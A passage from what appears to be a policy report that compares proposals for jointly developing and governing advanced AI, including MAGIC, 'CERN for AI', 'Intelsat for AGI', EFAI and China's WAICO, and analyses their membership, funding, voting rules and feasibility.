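The mood of the talks has varied. In September, the EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, warned that "ideological polarisation" could derail the agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*). Delegates at that month's meeting saw some convergence, and a few saw no reason to rush (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). In November, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's director-general, told delegates that they did not need "a perfect system for all time".

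Much of what poorer countries could have bargained with was text, which AI developers have already copied into their training data. Threatening to withhold it now would achieve nothing, though these countries may still control valuable new data, such as medical records or recordings of neglected languages. Love's approach would be easier to apply to AI. A group of countries, such as the African Union, could require AI companies to contribute to a common fund or provide cheap access for schools before selling to member governments.

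### What would be harder with AI?

The three later projects worked best when they gave members something that was hard to get alone and did not require them to risk their security. No European country wanted to pay for CERN by itself, and even the United States needed other countries to build or permit satellite ground stations. Countries have similar reasons to cooperate on AI. Forethought notes that the United States depends on its allies more for AI chips than it did for satellites, which gives the allies more bargaining power but could also make them hold out longer for a better deal.

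Private ownership would complicate such a deal. The American government controlled the bombs it offered to give up in 1946 and had a monopoly on the rockets that launched American satellites. Today companies own the leading AI models and nearly all the chips. The roughly $2 billion that COMSAT raised would buy less than 0.2% of Anthropic at the price of its November share sale. A government that wanted to share frontier AI would have to pay its developers, regulate them or take control of them, and each option would provoke a domestic fight before international talks began. Such a fight also damaged the Baruch Plan, because in 1946 the scientists who favoured international control spent much of their energy on a separate battle over whether soldiers or civilians should run America's own nuclear programme.

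AI also leaves less time to negotiate. CERN took almost five years to go from a proposal to a treaty in force. At the current rate of growth, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter would increase about 80-fold in that time. Intelsat's founders saved time by starting with a small group and postponing the hardest questions. An AI project could do the same, but at greater risk to the countries left out. Developing countries that joined Intelsat late had missed some early decisions about satellites, whereas those that joined an AI project late might find that the founders had become too powerful to need them.

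The projects also differ in how easily someone could copy what they shared. Using a particle accelerator or a satellite doesn't give someone a copy of it, so CERN and Intelsat could let many people use their equipment without losing control of it. Restricted access to an AI model works in much the same way. Model weights are more like the genetic sequence of a virus, which anyone with a copy can pass on at almost no cost. WHO negotiators have had trouble attaching conditions to sequences, which suggests that any conditions on weights would have to be set before release.

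AI's wide range of uses may be the hardest difference to manage. CERN could exclude military work because particle physics rarely required it, and armed forces that needed satellites built their own. The Baruch Plan tried to separate dangerous nuclear activities from peaceful ones but misjudged which fuel was safe. A single AI model can serve both peaceful and dangerous purposes, so an authority that owned every dangerous AI activity might have to own most of the industry, or else rely on classifiers like those in Claude Fable.

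Governments also have less reason to agree that AI is an urgent danger than they had with the atomic bomb. Hiroshima had shown what the bomb could do before negotiations started. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) contrasts the response to that bombing with the lack of international consensus about AI's risks. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can be sure of striking back after an attack, whereas AI's military value has no obvious limit. The superpowers could eventually accept limits on their arsenals because each already had enough weapons, but a country that leads in AI may never feel safe enough to stop.

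## Should countries build advanced AI together?

Countries that built advanced AI together would own the models and decide how to use them, so they would share knowledge, inputs, access, money and decisions all at once. No group of countries has yet trained a frontier model this way, but researchers have worked out several designs. These differ most in who could join and whether other developers would have to stop.

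*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest design, in which only one laboratory in the world could legally develop advanced AI.

Several other proposals are also called "CERN for AI" but differ greatly. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, sketches a civilian project that would gradually bring together the leading companies' work, ideally under American leadership. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) propose a European laboratory in *Building CERN for AI*, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank.

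Will MacAskill would instead model the project on Intelsat, the American-led satellite consortium. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains his proposal, "Intelsat for AGI", along with a draft treaty. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues would pool middle powers' resources and leave out the United States and China.

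| Design | Members | Funding | What members receive | Frontier development elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Any country that signs | Contributions from members, with no amount set | Scientific results, and later a share of economic gains | Illegal above a compute limit |
| Brundage's CERN for AI | The United States, its closest intelligence partners and chip-making countries, and eventually everyone | Compute, staff and money from companies and governments | Use of the best models, and weaker copies to keep | Undecided |
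| European CERN for AI | The EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, the UK, Switzerland and Canada | €30–35 billion over three years, mostly from the EU and governments | Research results, open models and licences | Continues |
| Intelsat for AGI | The United States and eight allies, then others | Members buy shares, with 52% for the United States | Returns on their shares and a say in decisions | Members stop it, and non-members that continue lose AI trade |
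| Middle-power partnership | Countries with AI talent and hardware, except the United States and China | Money, chips, data and staff | Cheap guaranteed access, licences and shared trade secrets | Continues |

### How the projects would work

Hausenloy and colleagues want a single laboratory, MAGIC, because they think a model could become dangerous during training, before any inspector tests it. Supervisors at MAGIC could watch each training run and stop it. Elsewhere, governments would order cloud companies to block training runs above a set amount of compute. These companies already track each customer's computing use, so Hausenloy and colleagues expect this to need no new monitoring system. Members would also track AI chips and refuse to export them to countries outside the agreement.

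The laboratory would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and look for ways to make them easier to understand and control. It would build stronger ones only after proving that these were safe. Members would first receive scientific results, such as new medicines, from AI systems designed for a single task.

A fixed compute limit would soon become too loose, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore lower it over time. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimate that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to fall more than 200-fold in three years to hold capability constant. About 450 H100 chips could then reach the lowered limit in a month, if each did 400 trillion useful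 operations a second. Many universities and small firms could assemble that many chips, so governments would have far more computers to watch.

MAGIC's own research could make the problem worse. For example, a way to get the same ability from a smaller model might improve safety inside the laboratory, but an outsider could use it to make the largest models much more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose vetting research before sharing it, even with member countries. This is sensible, but members might never see some of the research they pay for.

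Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility aside, and the precedents they cite are not very reassuring. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries stopped making chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but manufacturers could switch to other chemicals, whereas advanced AI has no obvious substitute. They also cite the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, but Klaus Fuchs was spying on it from inside.

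Members of Brundage's project would first design chips and data centres that could protect a model's weights from the most capable spies. They would then work on safety, partly by letting companies attack one another's models to find weaknesses. They would combine their compute and secrets to build AI well beyond human ability only after these two steps, because otherwise someone could steal it before anyone knew how to control it. Finally, they would spread its benefits through remote access, weaker copies and perhaps open weights.

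The project could begin with small commitments, so that nobody has to take a large risk alone. One company might contribute 1% of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. Companies and governments could also avoid that risk by signing promises that take effect only once enough others have signed.

The European laboratory would not depend on American companies joining. Petropoulos and colleagues propose giving its programme directors wide freedom to choose projects, as the American defence research agency DARPA does. The laboratory would keep sensitive work in-house, release some of its models openly and license others to trusted firms. Politicians from member countries would make major strategic decisions, and companies could only advise.

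Intelsat for AGI would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the chip industry. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group so that China is more likely to join later. Taiwan, which makes almost every leading AI chip, could still apply to join but would have no part in writing the rules.

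Members would use rewards and threats to bring in other countries, much as in Chips for Peace. A country that stopped training frontier models would get cheap restricted access, trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. The project would also reserve 10% of its shares for such countries, dividing half of them equally and half by population. If about 190 countries qualified, Malawi would own roughly 0.04% of the project. If the project were worth about $1.4 trillion, as Anthropic was when it sold shares in November, that stake would be worth around $550 million, or $25 for each Malawian.

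Partners could offer the United States money, researchers and a more secure supply of chips. If that did not persuade Washington to accept them, the allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or close their markets to American AI. MacAskill admits that many of these threats are far from what governments would do today, but thinks this could change if leaders believed AGI was close. The Dutch government, for example, might then fear being excluded more than a quarrel with the United States.

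Abecassis and colleagues base the middle-power partnership on the difference between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so ten countries can split the cost. Running it costs more as use grows, and each country can pay for what its own hospitals and ministries use. The partnership would have a few central laboratories, because researchers work better in large groups, but it could spread some of the computing across borders.

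The partnership would try to avoid competing on size alone by looking for better algorithms and concentrating on reliability, which banks and hospitals need before they can trust AI with important work. Abecassis and colleagues argue that even a failed attempt would leave useful data, infrastructure and trained engineers. But they add that only a model competitive with the frontier would free members from having to choose between dependency and weakness.

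### One project or several?

The main argument for a single project is that it could slow down without falling behind rivals. In the race models, a leader takes more care when its lead is larger, and extra teams usually increase the danger. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worked together, none of them would have to rush out a model to keep up with the other two. MacAskill thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

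But a merger ends only the races between its members. China might stay out of an American-led project and try to overtake it. The members might also use their lead to go faster. MacAskill wants the project to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but it would also put the project further ahead of its rivals and make it better able to stop. MAGIC is safer in this respect because it would limit capability until safety research caught up.

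The middle-power partnership would add a competitor to the AI race. Abecassis and colleagues hope that a responsible project would attract scarce researchers and push companies to behave better. That might happen, but as the partnership approached the frontier and its members became less dependent on American or Chinese models, the race would also become closer, creating a new danger.

The most serious argument against a single project is that it would concentrate power. A customer who dislikes Anthropic's terms can now buy from OpenAI, and a government can compare what the two companies tell it. Neither would be possible with only one developer. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought tentatively concluded in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that merging Western developers would do more harm than good, largely because it would concentrate power.

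MacAskill is more favourable to an international project, though also tentative. These positions are compatible, because involving several governments creates checks that a purely American merger would lack. Each member would fear domination by the others and insist on safeguards. But the safeguards in Intelsat for AGI apply mainly to the biggest decisions, and the United States could settle most others alone.

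Brundage replies that a project can keep its computers in one place while sharing control of them. Governments already do something similar with electricity companies, which may be monopolies but have to serve everyone. The public could help set the rules for the AI's behaviour and decide how much risk to accept. Some decisions could go to people chosen by lot, who would have no rival project to protect. The comparison with electricity is imperfect, though, because a government can use courts and police to discipline a power company, but a project with far more capable AI than anyone else might become harder to discipline than any company.

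Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, give another reason to consider an international monopoly: it would need less intrusive monitoring than a limit on everyone's research. Inspectors enforcing a limit must find out what each country is doing with its computers, while protecting a monopoly mainly requires stopping anyone else from collecting enough chips. If the United States and the EU pooled their resources, their lead might become so large that rivals gave up.

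That would not be enough if less advanced AI could help someone make a biological weapon, because that person wouldn't need the most advanced AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that one state, or a group of states, could take control of the monopoly and exclude everyone else from its benefits. They expect countries in the Global South to be especially wary.

Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a system like the Non-Proliferation Treaty the most feasible international option, because the leading powers would keep their position and submit to little inspection. But those powers could still race each other, so the system would be enough only if they eventually had little to gain from taking further risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too early to choose between non-proliferation, verified limits and a monopoly.

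Bureaucracy is a problem for any joint project. Brundage worries that a member with a secret AI programme could use its vote to delay the shared one while its own caught up. Petropoulos and colleagues would let the laboratory's director run daily work without political interference. They would also set up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a legal form the EU uses for public-private research. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that buys Europe's supercomputers, started work ten months after officials proposed it, while CERN took almost five years.

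EuroHPC also shows that a quick start does not guarantee a capable staff. EU auditors found that it missed its recruitment target and had only 36 staff, partly because it struggled to find specialists. Petropoulos and colleagues say their laboratory would need freedom to pay competitive salaries. A government might find it hard to justify paying a researcher over $1 million a year, but a laboratory that refused would lose many of the best candidates to private companies.

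A single project could also fail all at once. A thief could steal the world's best model from it, and a mistake in its approach to safety would affect everyone. Several laboratories would give thieves more targets, but each would hold less, and their researchers could try different approaches. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that more variety would probably speed up safety research and suggest that MAGIC could become a network of fewer than ten laboratories. Brundage would divide technical secrets among teams so no one person could leak them all. But these divisions would make it harder for outsiders to see what the project was doing.

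The case for a single joint project is strongest if it includes every close competitor and firmly commits to using its lead for safety. No current proposal has persuaded the United States and China to accept those terms. A project that met neither condition would concentrate power while much of the race continued.

### Would a joint laboratory distract from binding limits?

Some supporters of binding limits think a CERN for AI is a distraction. They argue that the version most likely to improve safety, in which the leading companies merge and pause, is unlikely to happen, and that the politically realistic version, a new laboratory trying to catch up, would do little for safety. They think the world mainly lacks enforcement and political will, which more research would not supply. They want a treaty limiting dangerous AI first, then an inspectorate like the IAEA.

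This is a good argument against presenting a European laboratory as a safety measure. It applies less to a laboratory that Europe wants for its own independence, because a treaty banning dangerous AI would not give a hospital in Warsaw a model that nobody could withdraw.

Binding limits may be as unrealistic as a merger. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case in which major powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention is not a clear exception, because its leading members already had nuclear weapons as a substitute, it had no system for checking compliance, and the Soviet Union broke it. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences when they barely worked, and the United States withdrew once they began to look useful.

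Limits on AI development could make a race more dangerous. If a treaty held every developer at the same level, all of them would be close enough to win by cheating. Preventing this would require detecting cheating quickly.

The two approaches can also work together. The Future of Life Institute (2024) described a plan to combine a CERN for AI, a laboratory that would do all frontier training in one facility, with an international agency that would supervise how the laboratory shared the resulting models. Only countries that agreed to safe computing practices and let others verify them could import large numbers of chips. This would give the laboratory the enforcement that critics say it lacks, but governments would have to agree on both institutions.

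### Could the middle powers afford it?

Abecassis and colleagues project the cost of staying at the frontier from their 2025 cost estimates for the Grok 4 training run and the Grok 3 cluster. They assume that past trends will continue, with the cost of the leading training run growing 2.4-fold a year and that of the leading cluster 1.9-fold.

| Cost, in billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
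|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.48 | 1.15 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading compute cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

Together, the middle powers could easily afford these sums. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea produce a combined $30 trillion or so a year, and the 2028 cluster would cost about 0.07% of that. The €25 billion that Petropoulos and colleagues set aside for data centres would also cover it.

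However, a developer needs more than one cluster and one successful run. The table leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the cost of running the model for users. AI chips last about four years, so the partnership would soon have to buy more. Abecassis and colleagues also cite much higher forecasts. Dario Amodei expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, and the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028.

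Company spending in 2026 also makes the table look optimistic. Anthropic's revenue and operating loss imply costs of about $17.6 billion in the third quarter. Two quarters at that rate would roughly equal the European laboratory's three-year budget. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic had also promised about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is more than 20 times the laboratory's budget, and Anthropic is one of the three leading American developers.

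This comparison overstates what a public project would need, because Anthropic uses much of its computing to serve customers. A partnership could train a model and leave members or private firms to pay for running it. But Anthropic's customers also fund its next model, whereas the partnership would depend on taxpayers until it had enough customers of its own. Governments in several countries would have to keep funding it through several elections.

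Compute may also matter less than the spending suggests. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and public estimates of the compute used have typically been too high. Individual training runs may therefore cost less than Abecassis and colleagues project, even though the total cost of competing is much higher than their table implies.

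This supports the partnership's plan to bet on algorithms instead of size, but the best algorithms are trade secrets, so the partnership would have to rediscover them or hire people who know them. Even so, Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers use it to test ideas. Meta had plenty of chips and data but struggled to reach the frontier, which Abecassis and colleagues attribute partly to a shortage of leading researchers.

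The partnership would also need American permission to buy many of its chips. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, getting enough computing power means using processors from American companies. The United States could refuse to export them, much as it restricted access to Claude in June 2026. The partnership would still be better off than a customer who rents a model, because the chips it had already bought would keep working after sales stopped. The Dutch and Japanese governments could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment in return.

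The middle powers could therefore afford to train a model fairly close to the frontier. Staying there would be much harder, and they would need researchers and reliable access to chips as much as money.

### What have countries built so far?

Switzerland has shown that public institutions can train a large model, though on a smaller scale. In September 2025 two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus and published its weights, code and details of its training data. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages.

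A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token, which gives about 6.3 × 10^24 operations for Apertus. By that estimate, most of the 2026 Claude models used at most 16 times as much computation, yet they are far more capable. Better methods and data probably explain much of the difference, which again suggests that chips alone would not bring a public laboratory to the frontier.

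Apertus is a national model, but partners in several countries help run it. Public AI, a non-profit network, offers it to the public on servers the partners contribute, and sends each request to one with spare capacity. Running a model together is easier than training one together, because each partner can join or leave without stopping the others. Sharing this work can reduce users' dependence on any one company, but it can't make the model more capable.

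In *AI Multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan propose extending this kind of cooperation. A small group of middle powers would jointly own and govern computing, data, models and applications over 36 months, starting with pilots in green energy trade, the valuation of nature and monitoring for biological threats. The pilots would need much less money than a frontier model and could show whether the partners work well together before they try to build one.

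The EU's joint efforts are larger but much newer. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission, according to the French president's office (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). They will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

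EFAI will be non-profit, and private partners have committed €800 million over five years (Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026)). That is €160 million a year, about a third of the estimated cost of training Grok 4. Two European research associations, Claire and euRobotics, had earlier asked for €100 billion over six years, according to Science|Business.

The computing time may be worth more than the cash. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) puts it at 100 million GPU-hours a year (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). The site's articles are machine-written, so the figure needs confirmation. It equals about 11,400 chips running all year. If the chips match the H100, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million GPU-hours. EFAI could then train one model a year with as much compute as the larger 2026 Claude models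 that Kaplan describes, but would have little left for the experiments that make such a run worthwhile.

Le Fil IA also reports that EFAI will study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world. This is close to the strategy that Abecassis and colleagues recommend, and is a better use of a small budget than copying existing chatbots. But if the research fails, Europe will still need American or Chinese models, and even if it succeeds, someone will have to pay for the large training runs that follow.

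Those runs would need bigger data centres. Abecassis and colleagues expected five European "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. The EU now plans seven, but it opened its call for proposals only on 30 July 2026 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026), so the 2027 date looks unlikely. If each had 100,000 chips, the seven would have about nine times the combined compute of the known clusters in the G7 countries other than the United States in October 2025. But ordinary businesses would probably want much of that compute, and a joint laboratory would have to compete with them for it.

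Krempl (2026) reports in *Europe's billion-euro offensive* that nineteen EU countries are also backing a separate industrial AI programme worth over €10 billion. The programme has far more money than EFAI, but because it aims to build up European industry, it may favour many useful applications over one very capable model.

In late November an EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026). If EFAI opens on time, five to 14 months of that period will remain.

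## Who should be a member, and who should have the votes?

Seven governments launched EFAI with the European Commission, MacAskill's project would have nine founders, and the United Nations has 193 members. A small group can usually agree faster, but the countries it leaves out have less reason to accept its rules. Membership also means little without influence, since a country can belong to an organisation for decades without changing any of its decisions.

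### What the voting rules do

| Rule | Example | Speed | Fairness | Leaders' willingness to join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | UN General Assembly, CERN | Fast if a majority is enough, slow if members insist on consensus | Equal for states but not for people | Low when decisions affect security |
| Votes by contribution | International Monetary Fund (IMF) | Fast if a few members hold most of the votes | Favours rich countries | High |
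| Double majority | Global Environment Facility | Slower, because two groups must agree | Protects both donors and recipients | Moderate |
| Veto | UN Security Council | Slow, and sometimes deadlocked | Favours whoever holds the veto | High for countries that get one |
| Votes for non-governmental groups | International Labour Organization (ILO) | Slower, because there are more parties to persuade | Depends on who chooses the groups | Higher for companies, lower for some governments |

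If every state has an equal vote, states with a small share of the world's people can hold a large majority. The 129 least populous UN members could reach two-thirds of the votes in the General Assembly, although less than a tenth of the world's people live in them. Blocs such as the EU complicate the count. The Marrakesh Treaty, which makes it easier to share books for blind readers, allows the EU one vote for each of its members that has joined. But none of them ratified it separately, so the EU has a single vote, according to KEI (2024). If the EU joined an AI organisation on those terms, its 27 countries would together have one vote, the same as Malawi.

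Votes weighted by contribution are easier for a leader to accept. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes in the IMF, and because the most important decisions need 85%, it can block them alone. Other organisations divide their members into classes. Under the *Agreement on the Establishment of the Global Green Growth Institute*, a country becomes a "contributing member" by giving at least $15 million over three years, or $10 million over the first two. Many middle-income countries could afford that. A threshold scaled to the cost of frontier AI would exclude most of them, because even 1% of the leading compute cluster projected for 2028 would cost about $200 million.

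A double majority is meant to satisfy both donors and recipients. If members of the Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in poorer countries, can't reach a consensus, a decision needs the support of 60% of the members and of donors that provide 60% of the money. Neither group can therefore decide how to spend the money without support from the other.

The weakness of double majorities and vetoes is that they make decisions easy to block, and in AI the effect of blocking depends on what is being decided. Disagreement keeps a model in the laboratory if releasing it requires a double majority, but lets a training run continue if stopping it requires one. A cautious organisation would therefore require broad support to go ahead with something dangerous but allow a smaller group to pause it. Members that lead in AI would dislike this, because a rival inside the organisation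 could use the pause to catch up.

### Could the United States decide alone?

MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI shows how much depends on the details of a voting rule. Forethought's draft treaty gives members votes in proportion to their shares in the project. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go free to countries in good standing, meaning those that neither attack members nor train frontier models without permission. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but companies would have no votes.

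Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone if every share carried a vote. Major decisions need two-thirds, including when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and what limits to put on the values that developers train into it. The United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to pass these, and the other eight founders would have just enough votes to supply them if they all agreed.

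American voting power increases if companies buy shares. If they bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the shares would carry votes, and the American portion of those votes would be 52/77, or about 67.5%. That is enough for a two-thirds majority without any other country.

The free shares may not carry votes either. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the extra benefits that only members receive, which suggests that a non-member's free shares would carry no votes, but the draft is not explicit about this. The table gives the American share of the votes under each reading.

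| Who holds the 23% | If the free shares carry votes | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 52.0% (52/100) | 57.8% (52/90) |
| Companies, or nobody yet | 67.5% (52/77) | 77.6% (52/67) |

The bottom row matters even if companies never buy a share. The project would sell the 23% in stages, and if unsold shares carry no votes, the United States would start with more than two-thirds of the votes. Other countries would have to buy shares to gain a check on it. If the free shares carry votes, those countries would need to buy just over 1% of the project, or about $14 billion at Anthropic's $1.4 trillion valuation. If the free shares don't carry votes, they would need to buy just over 11%, or about $154 billion.

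As another safeguard, MacAskill's summary of the proposal says major decisions would also need the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The United States would have to persuade five others, and any four founders could block a decision. But the draft treaty at the end omits this rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes.

The omission would matter a great deal if governments signed the text as it stands. Changing the treaty, refusing a new member and ruling that a country is no longer in good standing are all major decisions. A United States with 67.5% of the votes could therefore turn away the countries whose purchases would bring it below two-thirds, and then rewrite the treaty. The omission is probably an oversight, since MacAskill describes the note as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

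The original Intelsat avoided this problem by requiring the United States to win another 12.5% of the votes on important decisions, however large its own share was. A treaty for AI could copy this by counting the other members' votes separately. The American majority would no longer depend on who bought shares.

Even with that change, poorer countries would have little influence. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the project's board of governors, and Malawi's free shares would fall far short of that. MacAskill concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to stop one country from making every decision. The arrangement would also be temporary, because members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner.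 By then, though, a country that led the development of AGI might have little need for its partners.

### A coalition of democracies or a wider body?

Amodei would also start with a small group, but without a shared laboratory. In his June 2026 essay he proposes a coalition of democracies whose members would trade chips and chipmaking machines freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would adopt compatible safety rules, defend one another against AI attacks, and promise not to use AI to repress their own people. They could also agree on common standards for approving medicines, so that drugs discovered with AI reached patients sooner. As the coalition grew, countries would have more to gain by joining and more to lose by staying out. Amodei hopes the whole world would eventually join.

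The coalition could start quickly because its first members already trade and share intelligence with each other. It would also appeal to the United States because the country would give up almost nothing. Amodei has a commercial interest in the plan, since denying chips to China holds back some of Anthropic's competitors, but many people with no such interest also support export controls.

The essay gives no voting rule, and each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. The United States alone would therefore decide what American developers could release and who could use it, as it did in June 2026. The Netherlands might stop selling chipmaking machines to China for the coalition's sake and still have no vote on whether Dutch hospitals could use an American model. Coalition members would need at least a promise that they would be notified and consulted before one of them cut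 off the rest.

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, written for the Toda Peace Institute, Ryan (2026) objects that the dangers Amodei describes would not stop at the coalition's borders. A pathogen designed with AI would infect people regardless of their government's alliances. Ryan argues that managing such risks requires verification and legitimacy, and that a closed group would struggle to provide either. Inspectors need access to dangerous sites, which may be in countries the coalition does not trust. Governments are also more likely to obey rules they helped to write.

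As Ryan points out, developing countries appear in Amodei's plan mainly as recipients of benefits, although many are especially exposed to the risks. Their hospitals may have few spare beds for an epidemic, and their power and payment systems may have weak defences. Ryan wants the most exposed countries to take a central part in setting standards for testing and reporting. Under Ryan's proposal, a UN process would design ways to verify compliance, and a body with wider legitimacy than any one coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

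Ryan is right about verification, because a coalition of democracies could check a data centre in Texas but not one in China unless China agreed. The nuclear precedent also supports including rivals, since the Soviet Union helped to draft the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But it gives less support to equal treatment, because under the treaty five countries could keep their nuclear weapons while the other members had to go without them.

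The bigger difficulty with Ryan's plan is getting the leaders to accept it. Ryan mentions that negotiators spent a decade on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention before the United States rejected their draft in 2001. A body that could restrict an American AI model would ask for considerably more than the laboratory inspections in that draft.

Countries could use the two plans for different tasks. Those that share model weights or advanced chips have good reason to keep the group small because each new member is another place from which the weights or chips could leak. Common tests, inspections and warnings about accidents become more useful as more countries take part, and they don't require sharing weights. Ryan's proposal to give exposed countries a role in setting standards could therefore go ahead even if a small coalition kept control of the most capable systems.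 The exposed countries would influence how developers test a model but not whether anyone builds it.

### What do the existing organisations offer?

China has moved faster than the democracies in creating a formal organisation. It proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July.

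WAICO had 38 founding members by November, according to a report from China's state news agency (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). They add that China was the first to ratify the agreement and was still working to get the organisation running. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November (Kazakov, 2026, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*).

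The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026). The agreement also sets out how members will make decisions, but official accounts don't describe the procedure or give a budget. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (CCTV News, 2026) lists sovereign equality and consultation among the members' principles, which would fit either one vote per country or decisions by consensus. China would have a large advantage under either rule, because it hosts the organisation and has far more AI to offer than any other member.

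WAICO plans mostly to share knowledge and skills. CCTV News mentions training, joint research, technical cooperation and a service that matches countries that need AI with those that can supply it. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, adds common technical standards and support for open-source software.

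Anyone can already download the best Chinese open-weights models, so WAICO would add little by distributing them. It could do more by training engineers in Laos or Tanzania to adapt those models to local languages.

WAICO is much less likely to keep dangerous capabilities contained. CCTV News reports that membership will not place "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development, which makes joining easy but gives the other members little protection. Members can also cooperate with anyone else, so Indonesia could join WAICO and later join an American-led project, as long as that project did not require it to leave WAICO.

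At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The UN provides its own through a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both founded by a resolution that the General Assembly adopted in August 2025 (UN General Assembly's *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025)).

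| Body | Who takes part | How it decides | What it can share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | 38 founding countries by November 2026 | Procedure in the agreement but not in official summaries | Training, research, standards, help with open models |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, with no more than two from any country | Experts agree on their reports, and the General Assembly appoints them | Evidence about what AI can do and what risks it brings |
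| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies, researchers and civil groups | Discussion, which the co-chairs summarise | Experience, and a hearing for countries outside other forums |

The panel's members serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. They write a yearly report that may inform policy but must not tell governments what to do. The Dialogue meets once a year, and the resolution scheduled the first two meetings for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body covers military AI, although the prospect of military advantage is one of the main reasons states race to develop AI. Existing UN staff support both bodies, and neither has chips, models or a fund to distribute.

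Equal votes did help the General Assembly act without the leading country's consent. In February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 experts by an overwhelming vote over strong American objections, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). An American veto would have prevented this. The vote came less than six months after the founding resolution, so a universal body can be reasonably quick when it requires little of its members.

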